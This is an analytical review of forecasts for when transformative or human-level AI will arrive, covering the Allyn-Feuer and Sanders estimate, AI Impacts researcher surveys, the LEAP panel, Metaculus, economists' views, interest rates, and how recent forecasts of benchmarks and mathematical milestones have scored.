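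*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor. The paper lists ten conditions and estimates the chance that each will be met by 2043, given that the earlier ones are met.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
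| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
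| All ten | 0.4% |

The standard objection is that multiplying probabilities requires independent events, and these are plainly connected: cheap AGI would give companies a strong reason to build more chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that the conditions are "massively correlated" and reply that their figures already allow for it. The rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

holds however closely A and B are linked. Their 46% for chips and power supposes that the earlier conditions hold, and without that supposition they would have put it much lower.

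The multiplication is valid, but the inputs are very hard to estimate. To judge the fifth condition, a forecaster has to imagine a world where four doubtful things have already happened, and where AI has probably advanced much faster than she expects. If she keeps picturing something like the present, her estimate will be too low. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that their framework risks it. With ten conditions, small errors compound quickly. If every condition had the same probability, 58% each would give roughly their 0.4% overall, 79% would give about 10%, and 93% would give roughly even odds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the probabilities needed to exceed 10% unreasonably high.

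The chain may also leave out other routes. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* calls it "unnecessarily conjunctive" and expects AI to transform the economy long before it learns as quickly as people do. The commenter adds that developers already have systems learn from huge amounts of experience in parallel. Sanders, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, answers that the slow part is deploying a system, gathering data, retraining it and deploying it again. This reply is stronger for a robot learning nursing than for a program that can practise on a computer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that automating research and development would radically shorten timelines to AGI. If so, one breakthrough could make better algorithms, lower costs and better robots more likely at once.

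Sanders also quotes an objection to the last five conditions. If the technical steps have only about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the cases where they are, they will probably have finished just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. The objection is weaker if the technical estimates already assume no disruptions.

Removing all five derailments from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate raises the total only to about 1%, and dropping the learning condition as well raises it to just under 3%. Also dropping the condition that an AGI could run for less than $25 an hour raises it to 17%, so most of the disagreement with their estimate should be about that condition.

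Some of the conditions can be checked before 2043. Chip output, power supply, robot sales and the prices developers charge can be measured each year, although today's prices are for systems that do only part of a person's work. Nobody can confirm that the algorithms are sufficient until somebody builds AGI. None of the five derailments had stopped AI development by October 2026. If the risk is spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three years raises the total probability from 0.4% to a little under 0.5%.

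### Updating the starting figure

A base rate is a prior, so technical evidence should move it. How far depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2050 than if it were not. For example, counting researchers gives a prior of 11%. Someone who thinks the abilities of current systems are twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2050 should raise that to about 20%, and someone who thinks they are ten times as likely should raise it to about 55%.

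People can therefore agree on the base rate and still disagree widely about 2050, because no record of past cases shows whether to adjust it by a factor of two or ten. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a forecaster counts trials by computing power, its rapid growth has already raised her starting figure, so she can't cite that growth as a reason to raise it again.

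## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers are the obvious people to ask how far the abilities of current AI systems should shift a forecast from the base rate, although *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) points out that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting. By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI, and the largest surveys came later.

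### The surveys in order

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, published the earliest survey in 1973. Of the 67 computer scientists surveyed, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. Michie reported how many people chose each range of years, so his results don't include a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI that could be compared with later surveys.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but they defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. About 31% of the people they invited replied, and the median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040.

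Only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). People who choose to work on general intelligence probably think it is within reach. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found some support for this in a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were less uncertain about them.

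AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey went to 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and that 21% replied. AI Impacts used the same two conferences in 2022 and added four more venues in 2023. In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed those from people invited by mistake.

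| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some respondents answered only one of the questions, or neither. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The dates are also slightly uncertain. Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 date for HLMI, and when Adamczewski reran the published method on the 2023 answers, he got 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116.

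The 2022 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and the 2023 respondents gave it the same chance by 2027. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the 10% date was 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2023 survey, while the 50% date came forward by twenty years.

The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that second period. The addition of four venues doesn't seem to explain the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from those venues held similar opinions to researchers from the original two.

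Respondents' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average the dates moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later by 2022 and 2023, even though HLMI had moved earlier. This difference is hard to explain unless respondents based their HLMI dates on a general impression of the field, rather than on how long the individual tasks would take. The predicted dates for some of these tasks have since passed, which makes them a better test of respondents' accuracy than HLMI.

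*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same result as AI Impacts had found three years earlier. The survey also included some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. This second group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but individual researchers may change their forecasts a good deal even when the overall results of two surveys agree.

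### Combining the answers into one date

Each date in the table is the year in which the average of the respondents' gamma curves crosses 50%. Two numbers determine the shape of each curve, and they roughly correspond to how late the respondent expects the event and how uncertain they are.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both answer in 2026. Ana gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, and her curve reaches 90% in 2050 and 99% in 2060. Ben gives it a 50% chance by 2140, and his curve stands below 1% in 2050 and at about 1% in 2060. The average of the two is

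- in 2050, (90% + 0%) / 2 = about 45%;
- in 2060, (99% + 1%) / 2 = 50%.

The aggregate forecast is therefore 2060. Someone who took the midpoint between Ana's 50% date and Ben's would report 2090.

Suppose Carla answers too and agrees with Ben about everything. The median chance of HLMI by 2050 is then less than 1%, but the average is still about 30%, because Ana, one of the three, is nearly certain. Both figures are correct. A confident minority affects the average in proportion to its size, but the median doesn't depend on how far anyone's answer is from the middle.

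Averaging the years that respondents gave would be misleading, because a few in 2023 gave enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

The gamma curve also loses information. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but generally not all three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the 10% or the 90% answer has no effect on the fit. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed, so this problem matters little for the headline dates.

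The choice between mean and median matters more. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers because he thinks they concern much the same event. With these choices, the 2023 survey gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Merging the answers is a sensible compromise between two ways of asking if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but if they are different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

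### The chance by 2050

Adamczewski reads the 2023 survey's curves as giving HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110, and FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. Respondents therefore gave HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by 2050, and FAOL slightly less than 20%.

The 2024 respondents expected both sooner. If their curves have about the same shape as the earlier ones, they gave HLMI a roughly 55% to 60% chance by 2050 and FAOL a little over 20%. These are rough estimates, but even if they are off by a few points, researchers on average think HLMI by 2050 is somewhat more likely than not, and FAOL by then is unlikely but quite possible.

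The typical respondent thought FAOL less likely than that 20% suggests. Half of the people who got the FAOL question in 2023 were asked for the year by which it would be 10% likely, and their median answer was 2063. The other half were asked how likely it was within a set time, and their median answers were 2% by 2043 and 10% by 2073. So the median person in either half thought FAOL by 2050 less than 10% likely. The average is 20% because a minority gave much higher probabilities. Adamczewski's plots of the individual curves show this pattern for 2040 and 2060. For 2080 and 2100, they show two groups of respondents, one near 0% and the other near 100%.

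Opinions on HLMI are less polarised but still vary widely. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% of respondents said seven or fewer and 15% said fifty or more. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Respondents who are given years and asked for probabilities make later forecasts than those who are given probabilities and asked for years, although a person with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both. This gap appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

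The wording of the question has a large effect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents asked for a year put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away. The published figure of 24 years, or 2047, combines the two groups. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The median respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within twenty years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it 30%. Drawing straight lines between the median answers puts the chance of HLMI by 2050 at nearly 60% for the group asked for a year and a little under 40% for the group asked for a probability.

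Even for jobs that are easy to picture, forecasts depend on how the question is worded. When asked for the chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

It isn't clear why this happens. People asked for a year seem to choose round numbers that feel near enough to imagine, since the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. People asked for a probability may take the years given in the survey as a hint about what is reasonable, or may find it natural to assign a low probability to something that doesn't exist yet. I don't know of a good reason to trust one format over the other, and combining them, as AI Impacts does, is probably the best approach available.

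The effect distorts comparisons between rounds less. AI Impacts has used both formats in every round, so any bias they introduce should be about the same in 2016 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the blended 2022 forecast of 37 years. Respondents did move towards earlier dates, but the survey can't show whether the new dates are fifteen years too early or too late.

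### Why full automation comes so much later

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in all four rounds. In the latest round it was 56 years, compared with 17 years between the two formats. AI Impacts gave each question to a random subset of its respondents, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people being asked about occupations. It must come from the wording or the setting of the questions.

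Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might help explain the gap. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a collapse could therefore consistently give FAOL a later date. This can't be the main reason, though. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL less than 20%. For disruption alone to explain this difference, they would have to think there is a more than 60% chance of a disruption that blocks automation in those 24 years, as perhaps a few of them do.

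The two questions also differed in what came before them. People who got the FAOL question first estimated when four occupations would be automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Finally, they said when *every* occupation would be automatable. By then they had a hard case in mind, and FAOL can't come before the hardest occupation is automatable. People who got the HLMI question were asked about "every task" straight away, with nothing to remind them of the difficult ones.

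I suspect that many of them read "every task" as "nearly every task". In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks that people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. The step from 90% to 99% was therefore expected to take another 25 years. Someone who pictures 90% of tasks when asked about "every task" would give a date decades earlier than if they took "every" literally. If so, FAOL is the more careful answer of the two, because the survey made people look for exceptions.

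Some evidence points the other way. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then projected how long the rest would take at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI in 2023 and far below the 93 years for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area of AI, and AI can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, including any areas that don't exist yet.

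Some respondents may also have factored adoption into their answers, as RAND's reviewers did in their summary of FAOL, even though they were told not to. Economists have their own reasons for expecting the last jobs to be automated slowly, but most of these concern what happens to work once capable machines exist, which the question excluded.

Whichever explanation is right, most respondents can't have worked out a date for human-level AI before the survey. If they had, the change of wording from HLMI to FAOL would have shifted it by a few years, not by more than half a century. The HLMI date moved by 19 years over eight years of rapid progress, which is about a third of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates in a single survey. The dates seem better treated as an attitude that respondents turned into a number on the spot. That attitude is informed and has clearly shifted, and I would still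 trust it over a layman's, but it isn't precise enough to support an argument that depends on the difference between 2042 and 2060.

### Who is missing

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. The response rate in the previous round was 15%, and a reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened that survey and would have answered differently. The comment was about risk, but the same could be true of timelines, since people who find the subject silly are unlikely to spend time forecasting it. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias as best they could and found that most groups replied at similar rates. But such a check can only compare groups by observable traits, so it can't show whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

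In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A change in who replies could therefore move the average forecast even if nobody changed their mind.

The most important people missing from the survey are probably researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems, who have seen models and results that outsiders haven't. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey think these researchers are under-represented, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

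Researchers at AI companies would very likely give earlier dates than academics. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 91% of its staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. The staff are not all researchers, and the survey compares them with the public, so it doesn't show how far they differ from academics in the same field. They also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for jobs there.

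Including them in proportion to their numbers would not change the average much. If they made up a tenth of the sample and were all certain of both HLMI and FAOL by 2050, an average of 55% for HLMI among the rest would rise to about 60%, and an average of 20% for FAOL would rise to 28%. It matters more whether their answers should get extra weight because they know more, or less weight because of where they work, and averaging cannot determine which.

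The latest answers are also old. AI Impacts published them about 21 months after researchers gave them. In the roughly 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Another shift that large may not happen, but the 2042 date reflects what researchers believed before most of the systems in use today existed.

### Whether current methods are enough

Other surveys have asked researchers what it would take to reach human-level AI instead of when it will come. The best known is in a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

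The question behind this figure had no date in it, so the figure is not a forecast that AGI is far off, though sceptics often quote it as one. A researcher can think that scaling will fail and also that somebody will find a better method next year. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 suggests that quite a few researchers hold some such combination of views. According to Playtech, 52.4% of the poll's 103 respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought that current methods are enough. But 66% said that AGI already exists (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%). Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the respondents must be in both groups.

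A few of those people may have contradicted themselves by saying both that AGI exists and that it still needs a breakthrough. The rest must expect the breakthrough soon, so they are forecasting a new insight and not just more work on existing methods. Still, researchers have had several insights in the past fifteen years, and 2050 is 24 years away.

The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Respondents to the AAAI's question could take it to mean only larger versions of the models of early 2025, trained in the same way on more data, or anything built on neural networks. Someone with the narrow reading could answer "very unlikely" and someone with the broad reading "likely", even if they agreed on all the facts. They might also disagree about whether a method introduced after March 2025 was a breakthrough or routine engineering.

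## Forecasting panels, markets and how recent forecasts scored

Standing panels and forecasting websites are easier to assess than one-off surveys of researchers, because their participants also forecast events only a year or two away, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. The results give some indication of how far to trust the same people's long-range forecasts, which nobody can check for decades.

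### The LEAP panel on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in 2025 with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP includes few of the insiders whom AI Impacts surveys also tend to miss.

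The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and the experts' answers imply a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the 2039 figure as 25% because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, but their median arrival year under that assumption was 2047, which implies a 40% chance by that year.

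AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in late 2024 were more optimistic, giving HLMI roughly a 55% to 60% chance by 2050, even though HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not. Part of the difference may be statistical, since a confident minority raises AI Impacts' averages but not LEAP's medians. LEAP also counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it has.

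That condition is a way to settle questions that have no objective test, and it has already caused one mistake. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days or weeks. Readers pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would pick the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An expert who felt sure that 23% would pick it should have answered 23%, while giving the scenario almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the finding.

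The AGI question doesn't have this fault, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But it is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, so the date depends on how readily panellists concede that AGI exists, as well as on the technology.

### Metaculus and the economists

Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on its questions about "weak" and "strong" general AI has shrunk from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025. In late July 2026, the site listed medians of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, the latter about 18 years before LEAP's date. Part of that gap may come from the two groups' very different definitions of general AI. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect general AI soon are probably keener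 to answer these.

Neither forecast covers what would happen to jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put that question to academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked for economic forecasts under each. In the rapid scenario, which falls just short of HLMI, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and all of this is as cheap and reliable as human work.

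The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to either the rapid scenario or a "moderate" one, in which AI can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%. If the rapid scenario came true, economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. In that scenario, they expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

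Even when economists imagine machines that are better than people at most tasks by 2030, they forecast that more than half of American adults will be in the labour force in 2050. They may be right, because "most tasks" leaves some for people and because firms take a long time to reorganise. But the scenario stops in 2030, and some respondents may have assumed that the machines would not improve over the following twenty years. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would come, so agreeing on a date for AGI might not settle their disagreement about whether occupations will disappear.

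### The argument from interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (also one of Karger's co-authors) and Zachary Mazlish treated the bond market as a forecast because investors who are wrong lose money. They argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within about thirty years.

The reasoning starts from the way people save. Somebody who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to go without now, and somebody who expects to be dead has none. In either case people save less and borrow more, and interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. A standard approximation is

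r = δ + γg + x,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, δ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to a person who is getting richer, and x is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With δ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. If people expected 10% growth it would be 11%, and if they expected 2% growth with a 5% yearly risk of extinction it would be 8%. Long-term rates in 2023 were nowhere near either figure.

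The argument is strong against anyone confident of explosive growth in the 2030s, who should be able to profit by borrowing at today's rates. One reply is that the few people who hold such views have little reason to trade on them, so prices may not reflect what they know. Unless other investors come to agree early, a bet on extinction never pays, and a bet on abundance pays when money matters least. People who fear that AI will take their wages might also save more, to own some capital before that happens, which would push rates down. And if most of the gains went to a small group, average growth would be a poor guide to what ordinary savers expect for themselves.

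Low interest rates are evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth or a catastrophe, but they are hardly evidence about whether machines will match people at every task. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, economists expect growth only one percentage point above the 2.5% they expect anyway. With γ at 1, that adds one point to the interest rate, an increase that government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily hide.

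### Milestones in the researcher surveys

AI Impacts has asked about narrower achievements in each of its surveys, and some of these have since happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey about seven years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. AI had started writing high-school essays but had not yet mastered laundry or the video game Angry Birds. Good forecasts should produce mixed results like this, since about half of all events should happen before their median forecast dates.

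Researchers were asked in the 2016 survey when a program would beat the best Go players after practising no more games than a human champion plays. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March of that year, before they answered, but it had practised vastly more games than that, so its victory neither confirms nor refutes their forecast.

Language models improved faster in the year after the 2022 survey than most specialists expected. In the next round, Grace and colleagues found that researchers saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or fine-tune a language model (adjust an existing model with further training). Both milestones seem to have come early, though nobody appears to have tested them exactly as the survey worded them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes AI that writes most of the research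 code at leading companies and also generates and filters training data.

### The forecasts for unsolved mathematics

Researchers' largest known forecasting error is about mathematics. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has scored a range of recent forecasts, including his own. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics in about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

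The first claim came 21 months later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had shown that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI released both a paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Todd wrote later that month that nobody had formally validated the result and that doing so could take years.

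Progress on a second problem was much faster. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. The proof, which he found with the company's AI model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean code. A computer can confirm that such code proves a given statement, but people have to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a day later that the communities had done both. Specialists had already vetted the statement for Lean's shared library, two separate tools matched it to the one Alpöge had proved, and several independent programs checked the proof. A later article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, said that nobody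 outside the team had reported checking the statement, but the communities' own account is more direct and detailed.

The Clay Institute will take longer to award its prize, though little doubt remains about the proof. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

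Whether AI "solved" the problem is less clear. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, and Claude supplied key steps that he has not yet mastered. LEAP's question allowed for this by asking whether AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

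Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this one doesn't prove the forecasters were badly calibrated. It does favour the panellists who thought it more likely. A quarter of the experts had given it at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and another quarter had given it 10% or less, so the result was at least five times as probable on the first group's forecasts as on the second's.

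Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets stricter conditions, requiring that the AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast moved from August 2035 in the summer of 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement. Only 17 people had made forecasts by that June. The Riemann proof probably fails the independence condition. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might meet it but would still have to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the question remains open.

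These results also bear on whether the remaining obstacles to human-level AI require new ideas or only laborious work. Another proof from OpenAI, which covers the first half of the Yang–Mills problem in physics, looks like laborious work. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says the proof builds on a programme from the 1980s, and that ten people like the programme's originator would have finished the job by the 1990s. He sees no similar groundwork for the second half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The Riemann proof is harder to classify because nobody yet understands it. If mathematicians find a new idea in it, forecasters can no longer assume that new ideas must come from people.

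### Benchmarks, use and revenue

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, most of all in mathematics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

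Some later forecasts did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the actual scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with answers a computer can check, and fairly close for OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. It was twenty points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

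LEAP's forecasts, collected from the summer of 2025, soon looked too low. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. According to Todd, the best score reached 94% in September 2026. The table also includes the 80% time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes for software work. This is the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

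| Forecast | Forecasters | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, above most of LEAP | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd, above LEAP's averages | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
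| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most of LEAP | 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record time horizon was an hour and a half, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that before the survey closed. The median expert still didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, and the public didn't expect it until 2037.

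Todd ranks the forecasts of superforecasters and the public as the slowest overall, and those of AI experts as better but still too slow. The olympiad forecasts fit that ranking. In LEAP's latest round, however, superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030. Superforecasters also gave an earlier date for AGI. They may have learned from their misses, and if so, their old scores are a poor reason to discount their new forecasts.

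Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in the wrong units. On a hard benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% tends to be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, while a forecaster who adds two points each time has reached only 12 by the sixth figure. (No score can double past 100%, so the rule stops working near the top.)

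Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks for some time. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, with cash prizes, in which forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but not other indicators of AI progress. LEAP's members were right that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it.

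They were also overconfident in both directions. The machine learning researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. For AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could have fallen inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell before the answer was known that at least half of these people would be wrong, when only one in ten should have been.

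The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This count is less informative than a score for probability forecasts, because a 48% hit rate without stated probabilities could reflect either poor judgement or a preference for bold claims.

### What company leaders said

Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. Their most quoted claims are a weak test of this rule because most are not yet due.

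| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI, Tesla), December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI surpasses any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), 2025 | GPT-5 comes out in the summer | Summer 2025 | Met |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Open |
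| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "probably" during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | May 2030 | Open |
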